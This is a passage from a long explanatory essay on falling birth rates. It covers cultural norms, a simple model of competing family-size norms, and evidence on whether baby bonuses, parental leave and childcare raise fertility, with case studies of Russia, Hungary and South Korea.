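If so, culture had been correcting misgeneralized drives. The Church's ban on withdrawal and the British taboo on family limitation kept births higher than many couples would have chosen. Births fell when these norms weakened, and people need not have come to see small families as an ideal first. Boyd and Richerson describe a different failure, in which people copy a norm that lowers births. Both failures could have happened, one after the other, but correcting the first would require restoring an authority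 that people have stopped obeying, while correcting the second would require changing whom they admire.

### A trial and a television network

Beach and Hanlon propose that a court case may have changed the norms of British families on several continents at once. In 1877 two London activists, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, republished an American doctor's book on birth control and told the police where they would sell it, because they wanted a trial. The trial lasted five days that June, and newspapers all over the country reported it. The jury found them guilty of publishing a book that would corrupt public morals, but a higher court overturned the conviction on a technicality the next year.

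To test whether news of the trial mattered, Beach and Hanlon studied 98 districts outside London where a newspaper had opened within three years of it. Some of these papers opened in time to report the trial and others too late. Whether a town got its paper in 1876 or 1879 was largely chance. In districts with the earlier papers, births fell by an additional 2.7 per 1,000 women a year. When they repeated the comparison with other cutoff years between 1872 and 1882, new papers made a difference only around 1877.

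Newspaper articles about the trial mostly discussed whether married couples had a moral right to choose how many children to have. They didn't describe contraceptive methods, though pamphlets did, and Besant's own book had sold 175,000 copies by 1891. The trial therefore seems to have affected births more by making the subject respectable than by teaching new techniques. Later marriage can explain at most 30 to 40 percent of the effect, so most of it came from married couples having fewer children.

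These results show that a little more news led to somewhat fewer births. They are weaker evidence that the trial caused the national decline, because even districts without a new paper heard about it. Beach and Hanlon call it a "plausible catalyst" and accept that some other event might soon have had the same effect. But Britain's decline began decades before Germany's and, by Blanc's dating, more than a century after France's, so economic pressure alone does not explain the timing.

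Brazil offers a clearer test of what people learn from examples. Its total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no population control policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 percent. Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Rede Globo.

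*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 Globo soap operas from 1965 to 1999. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments gave out broadcasting licences as political favours. The researchers could therefore compare areas before and after the signal arrived.

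Women in areas that could receive Globo were about 6 percent less likely to give birth in a given year, a difference similar to that made by two more years of schooling. The drop was 11 percent among women aged 35 to 44 but close to zero among those under 25, which suggests that women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later. Poorer and less educated women responded most. Births in an area did not begin to fall until Globo arrived, so the network had not simply expanded into areas where births were already falling.

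Several details indicate that the stories mattered, not just access to television. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no clear effect on births. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their babies after characters in that year's *novelas*. Births also fell more after stories about people who rose in society, and among women close in age to the heroine. This is roughly what Boyd and Richerson would predict. But the characters were often rich and independent as well as childless, so viewers may have wanted a life that left less time for children rather than a small family for its own sake. The 6 percent effect is also small compared with the halving of the national rate over two decades, so television was at most one cause among several.

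### Whom do people copy?

Most people also learn from those they know. Colleran and colleagues studied women in Polish villages, where births had been falling for some time. Alvergne and Stevens report that a woman's community and social network predicted her fertility and use of contraception better than her individual characteristics did. Women influencing each other could explain this, but neighbours also share schools, employers and housing costs, and people tend to choose friends who resemble them. Colleran warns in a review that such effects are often hard to distinguish from an unmeasured local cause.

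Direct tests have given less support to the kin-influence hypothesis. According to Alvergne and Stevens, women in one Tanzanian population were more likely to use contraception if they had relatives on their mother's side, as were women in Thailand with wide family ties. In Gambia, having relatives made no difference. In Poland, women were more likely to use contraception if their female relatives did. So relatives do not reliably encourage births, at least once some of them have started to limit their own births.

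That doesn't quite refute Newson, whose argument is about how a whole community's norm shifts over generations. If everyone in a village shares the same norm, a woman with ten cousins nearby may behave just like a woman with two. But such an effect would be hard to distinguish from the other consequences of schools and cities, and nobody has yet demonstrated it.

Alvergne and Stevens also find no direct causal evidence that prestige bias spread contraception. In Ethiopia, modern methods caught on slowly at first, which would be surprising if people were eager to copy admired users. However, the researchers knew only part of each woman's network, so they could have missed some copying. The soap operas come closest to a direct test, but their heroines were fictional. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that norms affected births separately from local costs, but the evidence about whose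 example people followed is still weak.

### Two norms in competition

A norm of small families is at a disadvantage because people who hold it have fewer children to teach it to. Colleran describes several models of when copying from others can overcome this. In one by Ihara and Feldman, parents encourage education, educated children spend more time learning from teachers, and small-family norms spread along with the schooling. A model by Kendal and colleagues adds a tendency to conform. In that model, small families can spread even against strong natural selection, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too strongly to the existing norm.

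A much simpler model, offered here only as an illustration, shows what these have in common. Suppose that couples with a small-family norm have 2 children and all other couples have 3. Let *p* be the share of people with the small-family norm. Children start out with the norm of their parents, so among the children the share is

*p′* = 2*p* / (2*p* + 3(1 − *p*)).

This is always lower than *p* unless everybody has the same norm. As they grow up, the children meet people other than their parents, and some who began with the large-family norm give it up. The share then becomes

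*p″* = *p′* + *b* *p′*(1 − *p′*).

The number *b*, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly copying favours small families. It would be high where young people spend years with teachers and admire professionals with one child, and low where young people see few people outside the family. Closed religious communities are an obvious example of low *b*.

When the small-family norm is rare, inheritance multiplies its share by about 2/3, and copying then multiplies the result by about 1 + *b*. The norm spreads if (2/3)(1 + *b*) is greater than 1, which requires *b* to be above 1/2. When the large-family norm is rare, inheritance multiplies its share by about 3/2, and copying then multiplies the result by 1 − *b*. That norm comes back only if (3/2)(1 − *b*) is greater than 1, which requires *b* to be below 1/3.

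The thresholds differ because it takes a gain of one half to offset a loss of one third. Between the two thresholds, neither norm can spread when only a few people hold it.

| *b* | Small-family norm when rare | Large-family norm when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | shrinks by 13% a generation | grows by 5% a generation | large families take over |
| 0.4 | shrinks by 7% a generation | shrinks by 10% a generation | depends on the starting share |
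| 0.6 | grows by 7% a generation | shrinks by 40% a generation | small families take over |

For values of *b* between 1/3 and 1/2, the tipping point is *p* = 3 − 6*b*, which is 0.6 when *b* is 0.4. If 60 percent of people have the small-family norm, their smaller families reduce the norm's share among the children to 50 percent, and copying brings it back to 60 percent. The norm gradually takes over if its share starts above the tipping point and dies out if it starts below.

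The model is too slow to describe the declines in France or Britain. Even if *b* were 1, a norm that started with 1 percent of the population would need fourteen generations to reach a majority, and the real declines took far less time. People may have learned from each other many times during their lives, or many couples may already have wanted fewer children and needed only to hear that it was acceptable, as Beach and Hanlon suspect. The model also treats the change as permanent within a person's life, although Alvergne and Stevens report that one in five women who have used modern contraception stop while they still want to avoid pregnancy. But the gap between the thresholds doesn't depend on the speed of copying alone. It appears whenever a common norm is easier to maintain than a rare one is to spread.

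### Why the change is hard to undo

In a hypothetical farming society, *b* is 0.4 and nearly everyone has a large family. A few couples prefer two children, but their norm dies out. Then mass schooling and city life raise *b* to 0.6, and the small-family norm slowly spreads until 70 percent of people hold it. If *b* then returned to 0.4, the norm would keep spreading because its share is above the tipping point, even though the same conditions once kept small families rare.

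For large families to spread again from a small minority, *b* would have to fall below 1/3, lower than it was before the change began. Even at 0.3, the large-family norm would grow by only about 5 percent a generation while it was rare. Alternatively, a temporary effort could bring the norm back if it persuaded more than 40 percent of the population to hold it at the same time, reducing the small-family norm's share to below 60 percent. Copying and inheritance would then keep spreading the large-family norm.

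In real societies, this kind of persistence has further causes. Conformity protects large families at the start of Kendal and colleagues' model, but it would protect small ones once they were common. Parents who grew up with one sibling have less experience of a house full of children, and employers and builders come to expect small households. New information is also hard to withdraw, and births fell even though the jury convicted Bradlaugh and Besant. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, which is close to what the economist Robin Hanson means by cultural drift.

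In the model, a payment for having children would change how many children people have rather than whom they copy. Suppose that a benefit led couples with the small-family norm to have 2.5 children on average, while other couples still had 3. Births would rise at once, but the large-family norm would lose much of its advantage in number of children. Once rare, it could spread again only if *b* fell below 1/6. Because the benefit would not have brought back the old norm, the increase in births would probably last only as long as the payments continued.

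## How much do payments, leave and childcare raise births?

In 2015 two thirds of European governments and almost 40 percent of Asian ones had policies to raise fertility or slow its decline. Most family policies give parents money or time. Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart (2020), in *Effects of policy on fertility*, note that changing how many children people want is difficult, and that liberal democracies mostly regard trying to do so as improper. According to Gauthier and Gietel-Basten (2025), in *Family Policies in Low Fertility Countries*, some governments openly want more births and others mainly want greater equality, so a nursery programme meant to promote equality can achieve its aim without raising births.

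### What would have happened anyway?

In 2007 Russia introduced a large payment for second children. The economist Elizabeth Brainerd reports in *Can government policies reverse undesirable declines in fertility?* (IZA World of Labor) that births per 1,000 women aged 25 to 29 rose from 78.4 in 2006 to 99.8 in 2011. The payment may have caused the rise, but Russian births had collapsed in the 1990s, and couples who put off having children then might have had them anyway once life improved.

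A simple comparison can also hide a real effect. Norwegian municipalities with more childcare had lower fertility, probably because childcare had expanded faster where women found it hardest to combine work and children and where births were already low. When researchers allowed for these differences, more childcare went with more births.

Ideally, a government would give a benefit to families chosen at random, but few have tried this. Researchers instead look for reforms that reached some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their plans for children. These are called quasi-experiments. One common design, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two places. Suppose that births in a province with a new bonus rise from 50 to 55 per 1,000 women, while births in neighbouring provinces rise from 52 to 54. The estimated effect is

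(55 − 50) − (54 − 52) = 3 births per 1,000 women.

This is correct only if births in both places would have changed by the same amount without the bonus. Researchers can check whether births in the two places moved together before the reform, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

Another design, regression discontinuity, compares people on either side of an arbitrary cutoff. Austria extended paid leave from one year to two for children born on or after 1 July 1990. Mothers who gave birth in late June and early July should have been otherwise similar, so a later difference in their family sizes probably came from the leave.

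### The same births, two years earlier

Even a well-designed study can mistake earlier births for additional ones. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 women turn 28 each year. At that age, 800 of them have a first child, and 600 of those have a second at 32. The total fertility rate (TFR) and completed fertility are both 1.4. The government then offers a bonus for second children born in the next two years. A third of the couples who had planned a second child for year 3 or year 4 have the baby two years earlier, but nobody changes how many children they have.

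| Year | Second births with a two-year bonus | TFR with a two-year bonus | TFR with a permanent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 800 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 800 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 400 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 600 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A study that ended after year 2 would report a 14 percent rise in fertility, even though every woman ends up with the same number of children as before. A longer study of the two-year bonus would reveal the mistake, because fertility dips in years 3 and 4. A permanent bonus produces no dip, because the births that couples bring forward into each year replace those already brought forward out of it. The rate returns to 1.4 while the government keeps paying the bonus, and would fall below 1.4 only if the bonus ended.

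In an American experiment in the 1970s, researchers assigned families in six cities to different health insurance plans, some of which made all care free for three to five years. Women with free care had 29 percent more births than the control group. But they knew the free care would end, which gave them a reason to have babies while it lasted. So even with random assignment, the study could not establish whether they had larger families in the end.

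Having children earlier can still lead women to have more of them. A woman who has her second child at 30 has more time to have a third than one who has it later, and some couples who wait find that they can no longer conceive. Researchers have to follow women for a decade or more to measure this effect, and other policies often change in that time.

### Childcare, leave and cash

*Can Policies Stall the Fertility Fall?* (Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, 2021) reviewed 35 experimental and quasi-experimental studies from Europe, North America and Australia. It concluded that expanding childcare raises completed fertility, whereas larger cash payments have temporary effects. It also found larger effects of parental leave than earlier reviews had, mainly because of new studies from Central Europe. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, 2023) updated the review,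 adding evidence from Israel and South Korea.

The childcare evidence is strongest in Norway, where the share of preschool children with a childcare place rose from zero to 60 percent over several decades. Each additional percentage point was associated with 0.7 percent more children per woman by age 35. Hart and colleagues put the total effect at 44 percent, which would make this the most successful policy they reviewed. Estimates from Germany are less than half as large. There, a rise of 10 percentage points in places for children under three raised births by 2.8 percent, mostly second and third births.

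The price of childcare also affects births. When Sweden announced a cap on nursery fees, first births among married couples rose by 9.8 percent before the cap took effect. Couples were evidently responding to what they expected a child to cost, though such a quick rise could partly reflect couples having children earlier rather than having more of them.

Studies of parental leave seem to contradict one another. Norway lengthened its leave six times between 1987 and 1992, and only one extension had even a marginal effect on family size 14 years later. Sweden's extension from 12 to 15 months had no effect. Yet in Austria, mothers who got a second year of leave were 14 percent more likely to have another child within three years, and 5.7 percent more likely within ten.

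Thomas, Rowe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 changes in leave policy in *The effect of leave policies on increasing fertility* and offer an explanation for the studies' conflicting results. Suppose a country adds three weeks of leave for babies born from 1 July. A mother who gave birth in June misses the extra weeks, but both she and a mother who gave birth in July would get them with their next child. Comparing the two shows whether a slightly longer leave with one baby makes a woman want another, but not whether the prospect of longer leave encourages births. According to Thomas and colleagues, every study that found no effect or a negative one had this limitation, and every study that found a positive effect had captured the incentive for future children. The Austrian reform, for example, also gave mothers longer to qualify for the benefit again with their next baby.

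Leave can also help some parents at the expense of others. In 2007 Germany replaced a flat, means-tested benefit of up to 24 months with 12 months of pay linked to earnings. One study found that this raised the yearly chance of a birth by 16 percent among high-earning women relative to low-earning women. But another found that the poorest mothers, who had lost money, became less likely to have another child. Some of the 16 percent difference may therefore come from fewer births among poorer women.

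Researchers' views have changed most on cash payments. By 2023 they had followed families in Spain and Quebec for longer and had studied local baby bonuses in South Korea. Hart and colleagues now see growing evidence that payments have lasting effects on completed fertility, the number of children people have over their lifetimes, though most studies still cover only the first few years.

They also warn that journals are more likely to publish positive results, and that researchers often test many subgroups and then emphasize the ones that responded. If a policy does nothing and a researcher tests ten independent subgroups at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to respond. But most studies miss people who have a child because their friends or colleagues did. If births spread in that way, comparing those who received a benefit with those who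 didn't will understate its effect.

### What an additional birth costs

Since a government can't tell which births a bonus has caused, it has to pay for all of them. If the bonus is *b* and births rise by a fraction *e*, then

cost per additional birth = *b*(1 + *e*) / *e*.

A $5,000 bonus that raises births from 100 to 105 costs $525,000 in total, or $105,000 for each of the five additional births. This calculation leaves out the cost of schools and other services, and the taxes these children will later pay.

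*Expand the Child Tax Credit* (Stone, 2025) lists the size and estimated effect of many such benefits. Lyman Stone directs the Pronatalism Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. He expresses each benefit as a single sum, measured as a share of GDP per person. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to his figures. For benefits that a government cut, that column shows the saving per birth lost.

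| Policy | Change in benefit per child (share of GDP per person) | Change in births | Cost per additional birth (multiples of GDP per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's 1988 bonus, short run | +23% | +9% | 2.8 |
| Quebec's 1988 bonus, long run | +23% | +2% | 11.7 |
| Spain's cheque, introduction | +12% | +3% | 4.1 |
| Spain's cheque, withdrawal | −10% | −6% | 1.7 |
| Israel's child allowances, cut | −29% | −29% | 1.0 |
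| Russia's maternity capital, second births | +66% | +37% | 2.4 |

Quebec paid families up to C$8,000 after a birth, with the largest sums for third and later children. The economist Kevin Milligan compared the province with the rest of Canada and found that fertility rose by 12 percent on average, and by 25 percent among families who qualified for the full amount, as one would expect if money was the cause. But Milligan had only about five years of data. Researchers who followed women for longer estimated a lasting effect of 2 percent, and another study found none. At today's American GDP per person, roughly $87,000, the short-run estimate implies a cost of about $240,000 per additional birth and the long-run estimate about $1 million. The estimates differ almost entirely because the short-run one includes births that families would have had later anyway.

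Spain introduced a universal payment in July 2007 with immediate effect, so the economist Libertad González could compare conceptions just before and just after. Conceptions rose, abortions fell, and fertility was about 5 percent higher over the next two and a half years. A later study, whose estimates appear in the table, found that the effect lasted among highly skilled parents. When the government withdrew the payment in 2010, births fell mainly among parents who were less skilled or out of work. This fall strengthens the case that the payment had raised births. It doesn't show how many births would not have happened otherwise, because an end date can also lead couples to have children sooner than they had planned.

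Israel raised and then lowered its child allowances between 1999 and 2005, by amounts that depended on how many children a family had. Cutting the monthly payment for another child by 2 percent of average income lowered a mother of two's yearly chance of having a third by nearly one percentage point. This response is strong, and the cheapest in the table. However, Stone applies the figure to all births, whereas the study covered only women who already had at least two children, as IZA World of Labor points out. The result is therefore little evidence of how payments affect couples deciding whether to have a first or second child, which is the more important decision in most of Europe. *How religion shapes fertility responses to pronatalist policies* (IZA World of Labor, 2025), which discusses a Soviet reform in the Baltic republics, suggests that religious upbringing may also affect how people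 respond to such benefits.

Russia's programme, maternity capital, was much larger. From January 2007, a family that had a second or later child received a certificate for 250,000 rubles (about $10,000), more than the average worker earned in 18 months. Families could spend it on housing, a child's education or the mother's pension, and 88 percent chose housing. Sorvachev and Yakovlev (2020), in *Short- and Long-Run Effects of a Sizable Child Subsidy*, found that births rose by 10 percent soon after the programme began and by more than 20 percent in the long run. The public first heard of the plan in October 2006, so couples could not have prepared for it much earlier. Most regions later added their own payments, and fertility responded to these too.

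Sorvachev and Yakovlev put the cost at about $50,000 per additional birth, five times the payment. The programme also raised house prices, so people who bought a home without having another baby paid more. In a fifteen-year follow-up, *Long-Run Fertility and General Equilibrium Effects of a Universal Child Voucher Program*, Yakovlev and Sorvachev (2025) report that completed fertility has already risen among a large group of women. Other researchers credit outside factors with part of the rise, according to *Social Policy in Demand* (2025). But births rose most in regions where the certificate would buy more living space, which is hard to explain by a general recovery. Of these four policies, Russia's has the best evidence of a large and lasting effect.

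### Two readings of the same evidence

The economist Leonard Lopoo argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that baby bonuses are expensive and ineffective because they mostly pay for children couples would have had anyway. In *Expand the Child Tax Credit*, written partly in reply, Stone reviewed 43 studies and found that larger benefits generally have larger effects. On average, a benefit per child worth 4 percent of GDP per person is associated with 1 percent more births.

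Stone then examined 17 countries that greatly expanded cash benefits after 2000. The reforms cost about 0.7 percent of GDP on average, and in Stone's preferred estimates they raised fertility by about 9 percent, or 0.09 to 0.18 births per woman. But the result depends heavily on how the analysis adjusts for existing trends. One of the four versions in Stone's appendix adjusts for worldwide changes from year to year but not for each country's own trend, and it gives an implausibly high 0.59 births per woman. Adding the country trends lowers the estimate to 0.14.

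Stone also compared each country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the reform. Eight of the 17 countries did clearly better than their controls, two did worse and seven were unclear. Without the countries whose controls had matched them poorly even before the reform, five did better, two did worse and five were unclear. Stone takes this as support for the view that fertility generally rises after such reforms. A sceptic could fairly reply that fewer than half of the countries clearly benefited.

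Part of the disagreement is about which studies to trust. Australia introduced a baby bonus in 2004, worth about 7 percent of GDP per person. Stone lists six studies, which estimate that it raised births by 1 to 12 percent. By the formula above, each additional birth cost anywhere from two thirds of GDP per person to seven times GDP per person. Hart and colleagues found no Australian study with a good enough design to include. Stone's average covers more studies because it includes weaker ones, but Bergsvik and colleagues found that stricter designs more often show no effect.

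Disagreement about timing is narrower than the argument in the press suggests. Stone accepts that the effect on completed family size is about a third of the short-run effect. By that rule, a 9 percent rise in the yearly rate would eventually mean roughly 3 percent more children. *Can Uncle Sam Boost American Fertility?*, an earlier article from Stone's own institute, the Institute for Family Studies, allowed that payments might have no lasting effect.

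Stone compares long-run births in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which were one country until 1993. Slovakia cut family benefits more deeply than the Czech Republic, which raised them from 2005. Among women who turned 30 between 1980 and 1993, Slovaks had on average 0.17 more children than Czechs by age 40. Among those who turned 30 in 2013, Czechs had 0.14 more. This is a large reversal in actual family size, so changes in the timing of births can't easily explain it. But this is only one pair of countries, and much besides family benefits changed in both after communism.

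The remaining dispute is about what counts as success. Stone calculates that an additional 0.05 to 0.15 children per woman, if the increase lasted, would mean 10 to 30 million more Americans by 2100. Stone also considers earlier births a benefit in themselves, since 22 percent of American women of reproductive age in a 2024 survey wanted a child within two years but only about 10 percent were likely to have one. If the aim is to help people have the families they want, a bonus that leads them to have children sooner does some good even if it doesn't increase the total number of births.

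Sceptics often judge payments by whether they restore replacement fertility. PBS's *What does it take to increase birth rates?*, for example, notes that Singapore and Germany both pay parents but remain below replacement. This is a good reason to doubt that payments can solve the problem alone, but it doesn't show that they have no effect, since births in both countries might have been lower without them. Brainerd's conclusion that well-designed policies raise births modestly, but that wider opportunities for women and higher returns to education have had more influence, seems to fit the evidence best.

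### The price of replacement

The American TFR is about 1.6, so reaching 2.1 would take 31 percent more births. If it takes benefits worth 4 percent of GDP per person to raise births by 1 percent, a family would have to receive benefits worth 125 percent of GDP per person for each child. That is about $108,000, or a little over $8,000 a year until the child is 18. Stone reaches a similar figure, $7,000 to $9,000 a year, and estimates that it would cost the government an extra $550 billion to $800 billion a year. Stone considers this unaffordable and proposes a smaller tax credit.

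Even that estimate may be too low, because most of the studies behind the 4 percent figure measure effects over a few years. If the effect on completed fertility is a third as large, the benefit would have to be about three times as large, or $25,000 a year for each child, and Stone's annual cost would triple to between $1.65 trillion and $2.4 trillion. This is pessimistic, because some of the studies did measure long-run effects. The gap is twice as wide for a country with a TFR of 1.3, which would need 62 percent more births and, even at the short-run rate, benefits worth two and a half times GDP per person for every child.

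These figures rest on the assumption that doubling a payment doubles its effect, and few countries have tested payments this large. Only one benefit in Stone's list, which Poland introduced in 2016, is worth more than 125 percent of GDP per person. One study found that it raised births by 27 percent, but Stone's comparison with a synthetic control showed no clear effect. The first couples to respond to a payment are probably those who had already nearly decided to have a child. Persuading people who are content with one child, or who have no partner, would presumably cost more, if money could do it at all.

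To fund a very large programme, governments would also have to raise taxes, partly on the families they were trying to help. Home sellers could take some of the programme's money through higher prices, as in Russia. Parents might spend much of the rest on the children they already had, as Becker's trade-off implies.

Childcare may give better value where few families have it, but coverage can't exceed 100 percent. Raising births by 31 percent would take about 45 percentage points more coverage at the Norwegian rate and more than 110 points at the German rate, which is impossible. A country that already has a nursery place for most children can't repeat Norway's expansion.

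A large programme could do better than these sums suggest. If enough couples had a third child, larger families would become more familiar, and others might follow their example without being paid more. Studies that compare neighbours or birth dates would mostly miss this effect. In the simple model of competing norms, though, payments alone did not produce such a change.

Fertility continues to decline. Stone compared 30 countries using a measure of fertility that removes the effects of timing, and found that it rose only in Hungary and Slovakia between 2014 and 2023. It did not rise in Canada, Poland or Lithuania, although all three expanded their cash benefits during those years. Payments can keep births higher than they would otherwise have been even as births fall, so a government that wanted to hold fertility steady might have to keep increasing its payments.

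## Why did births fall in Hungary and rise in South Korea?

Hungary and South Korea have both spent heavily to raise very low birth rates, and their rates have lately moved in opposite directions. Hungary's total fertility rate (TFR) rose from 1.25 in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021, then fell to 1.31 in 2025. The BBC's *What one country's experiment says about attempts to boost birth rates* reports that South Korea has spent more than £215 billion since 2008. Its TFR still fell from 1.19 in 2008 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.80 in 2025 and 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. Hungary's rate fell while most of its benefits were still in place, and South Korea's fell through fifteen years of spending before it rose, so the amount spent can't by itself explain why either rate changed direction.

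### Loans for couples who promise children

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and made a fertility rate of 2.1 by 2030 one of its main goals. *Hungary's ongoing demographic decline*, a commentary from OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, describes the measures that followed. The government restored long parental leave, which pays insured parents 70 percent of their earnings, up to about €1,000 a month, until the child is two. Uninsured parents get a flat rate of about €71 a month until the child is three. Tax relief rises with the number of children, and mothers of four or more pay no income tax. The government extended this exemption to mothers of three in October 2025 and began extending it to mothers of two in 2026.

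Hungary added housing subsidies for families in 2015 and the "baby-expecting loan" in 2019, according to the Green European Journal. The loan let a married couple borrow 10 million forints (about £25,000) without interest if they promised to have children. Couples who break the promise may owe penalty interest. The BBC spoke to a couple in Debrecen who were waiting for the result of their third round of IVF and could owe up to 3.5 million forints if it failed. Hungary's central bank reports that one in five couples who took the loan five years ago have had no children. The scheme also lent money to couples who would have had children anyway.

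The OECD put Hungary's family spending at 3.1 percent of GDP in 2019, three quarters of it in cash and tax relief. The government's figure was 5 percent, probably because it used a different method.

Many of the benefits were open only to married couples, and the number of weddings doubled from about 35,000 in 2010 to 72,000 in 2021. OSW attributes much of this boom to couples who already lived together and married to qualify, so it was weak evidence that more people were starting families. Once these couples had married, weddings declined, to 46,600 in 2025, according to Telex's *Number of births in Hungary at lowest since 1949*.

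### A higher rate but hardly more births

Hungary had 90,000 births in 2010 and 92,000 in 2020. The TFR rose much more than the number of births because there were fewer women of childbearing age. *Evaluating pronatalist policies with TFR brings misleading conclusions* (Lutz, Sobotka and Zeman) argues that even the rise in the TFR was mostly a tempo effect, meaning that it came from a change in when women had children rather than how many they had. The average age at which Hungarian women had their first child jumped from 25.1 in 2000 to 27.7 in 2010, which pushed the TFR down. By 2020 the average age had risen only to 28.4, so postponed births lowered the TFR less.

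A formula by the demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney shows how much this could matter. If the average age at birth rises by *r* years each year, then

observed rate = underlying rate × (1 − *r*).

For first births, *r* was about 0.26 in the 2000s and 0.07 in the 2010s, so the observed rate would have risen from 74 percent of the underlying rate to 93 percent. That is an increase of 26 percent without any woman having more children, and the TFR rose by 27 percent. The match is partly luck, since the TFR also includes later births and the pace of delay varied from year to year. But Lutz and colleagues report a measure that adjusts for timing and for how many children women already have, and it stayed at around 1.5 to 1.6 throughout the decade.

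Lyman Stone's comparison of 30 countries, which also removes the effects of timing, did find a rise in Hungary between 2014 and 2023. The two results cover different years, so a small real gain is possible. Family policy may also have helped slow the trend toward later births, as may the recovery from the debt crisis Hungary faced in 2010.

*Hungary's demographic decline deepens in 2025* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) cites experts who say the total fertility rate rose mainly because the large generation of the 1970s reached childbearing age. This is unconvincing, because a large generation can raise the number of births, but the rate measures births per woman. These women had also reached childbearing age long before the rise began, when even the youngest were about 30.

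### Why the Hungarian rate fell again

The end of a long delay in childbearing can explain why Hungary's TFR rose to about 1.6, but not why it then fell well below 1.5. About 72,000 children were born in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1949. *5,790 children are born and 9,167 people lose their lives*, a release from the national statistical office (KSH), reports a TFR of 1.27 for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.28 a year earlier. *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows* (Gaál, 2026) reports 1.29 for January to October, compared with 1.31 a year earlier.

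Smaller generations of women explain only a minor part of this decline. Between 2020 and 2025, births fell by 22 percent and the TFR by about 18 percent, so roughly four fifths of the drop came from women having fewer births at each age. In the first half of 2026, by contrast, births fell by 2 percent while births per 1,000 women of childbearing age rose very slightly.

Couples who had children earlier than planned probably explain more of the fall. Eva Fodor of the Central European University told the BBC that the policies led a group of people to have children they would have had anyway, only sooner. As in the earlier baby bonus example, this would cause a later dip only if the benefits ended or shrank, and some of Hungary's did shrink. The government restricted one housing subsidy to rural areas and lowered the age limit for the baby loan from 41 to 30, which gave older couples a reason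 to act before the change and left fewer of them eligible afterward.

Inflation also reduced the value of the benefits. Prices rose by an average of 14 percent in 2022, the year the decline began, cutting the real value of a fixed 10-million-forint loan by about an eighth. OSW notes that between 2010 and 2023, Hungarian fertility tended to be high when inflation was low. But this pattern comes from one country over a short period, and the pandemic and the war in neighbouring Ukraine could also have discouraged couples from having children.

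Comparisons with other countries give mixed results. The BBC notes that the Czech Republic had a similar rise and fall without such extensive measures (though it had raised family benefits from 2005), which suggests that the whole region had the same shocks. But the Washington Examiner's *Hungary's little baby bust* finds that Hungary's rate fell by 14 percent in two years, while the rates in six of its neighbours, which don't include the Czech Republic, fell by an average of 2.3 percent. Regional shocks can't easily explain such a large difference, but earlier births and shrinking benefits might, because both would have affected Hungary more.

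Hungary's benefits favoured people with good jobs. Tax relief is worth little to a family that pays little tax, so the poorest families, many of them Roma, gained far less than the middle class. *How cash support and tax relief may matter for third births* (Spéder, Murinkó and Oláh, 2020) found that flat-rate cash encouraged less educated Hungarian parents to have a third child, while tax relief had a similar effect on highly educated ones. Putting more of the money into flat payments might therefore have changed which families had more children, and possibly increased the total number of births. But the benefits already favoured the middle class while the birth rate was rising, so this bias can't explain why it later fell.

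Location may have mattered as much as income. The philosopher János Tóth, who studies population at the University of Szeged, thinks the incentives worked best for the rural lower middle class, because the same money buys much less in a city. In the first half of 2026, births fell 11.4 percent in Budapest but rose 5.5 percent in Northern Hungary. This fits Tóth's account, although half a year of births is not much evidence.

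### What the policies may have prevented

Fruzsina Skrabski, who works for a Hungarian pro-family organisation, told the BBC that without the policies there would be "hundreds of thousands of fewer children". Hungary had roughly 1.3 million births between 2011 and 2025. If the policies caused 200,000 of those births, they raised the total by about 18 percent. That is twice the effect Stone estimated for large expansions of cash benefits elsewhere, so a smaller gain is more plausible. The number of families with three or more children grew during the 2010s, but it fell from 146,000 in 2020 to 125,000 in 2024.

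The demographer Tomáš Sobotka, one of Lutz's co-authors, calls the programme "clearly a failure" judged by its own aims. The TFR would have to rise by more than 60 percent in about four years to reach 2.1 by 2030.

Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, but the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has kept much of the system. In October he said that the rules for the baby loan and the housing subsidy would stay the same (Németh, 2026, *Magyar Péter*). The government will also double the monthly family allowance from 2027, at an additional cost of 300 billion forints a year, according to ma.hu's *Magyar Péter* (2026). The allowance will cover more than 1.6 million children.

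Gondola's *KDNP* (2026) reports that the opposition Christian Democrats object to the new budget ending the income tax exemption for mothers of two when they turn 40. Few women have another child after that age, so this cut is unlikely to affect births much. The larger allowance may be more informative. If Spéder and colleagues are right, it should lead to more third births among less educated parents than among highly educated ones.

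### Weddings and births in South Korea

Births in South Korea fell from 438,000 in 2015 to 230,000 in 2023, then rose to 255,000 by 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, births were 14.3 percent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

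Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, separates the causes of the first year's increase. Births in any age group equal

*W* × [*m* × *f*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *m*) × *f*<sub>n</sub>],

where *W* is the number of women, *m* is the share who are married, *f*<sub>m</sub> is births per married woman and *f*<sub>n</sub> is births per unmarried woman. By comparing these four quantities in 2023 and 2024, Lee estimates how many births each change added or removed among mothers aged 25 to 44.

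| Change from 2023 to 2024 | Effect on births |
|---|---|
| More births per married woman in her thirties | +14,465 |
| More births per unmarried woman | +2,679 |
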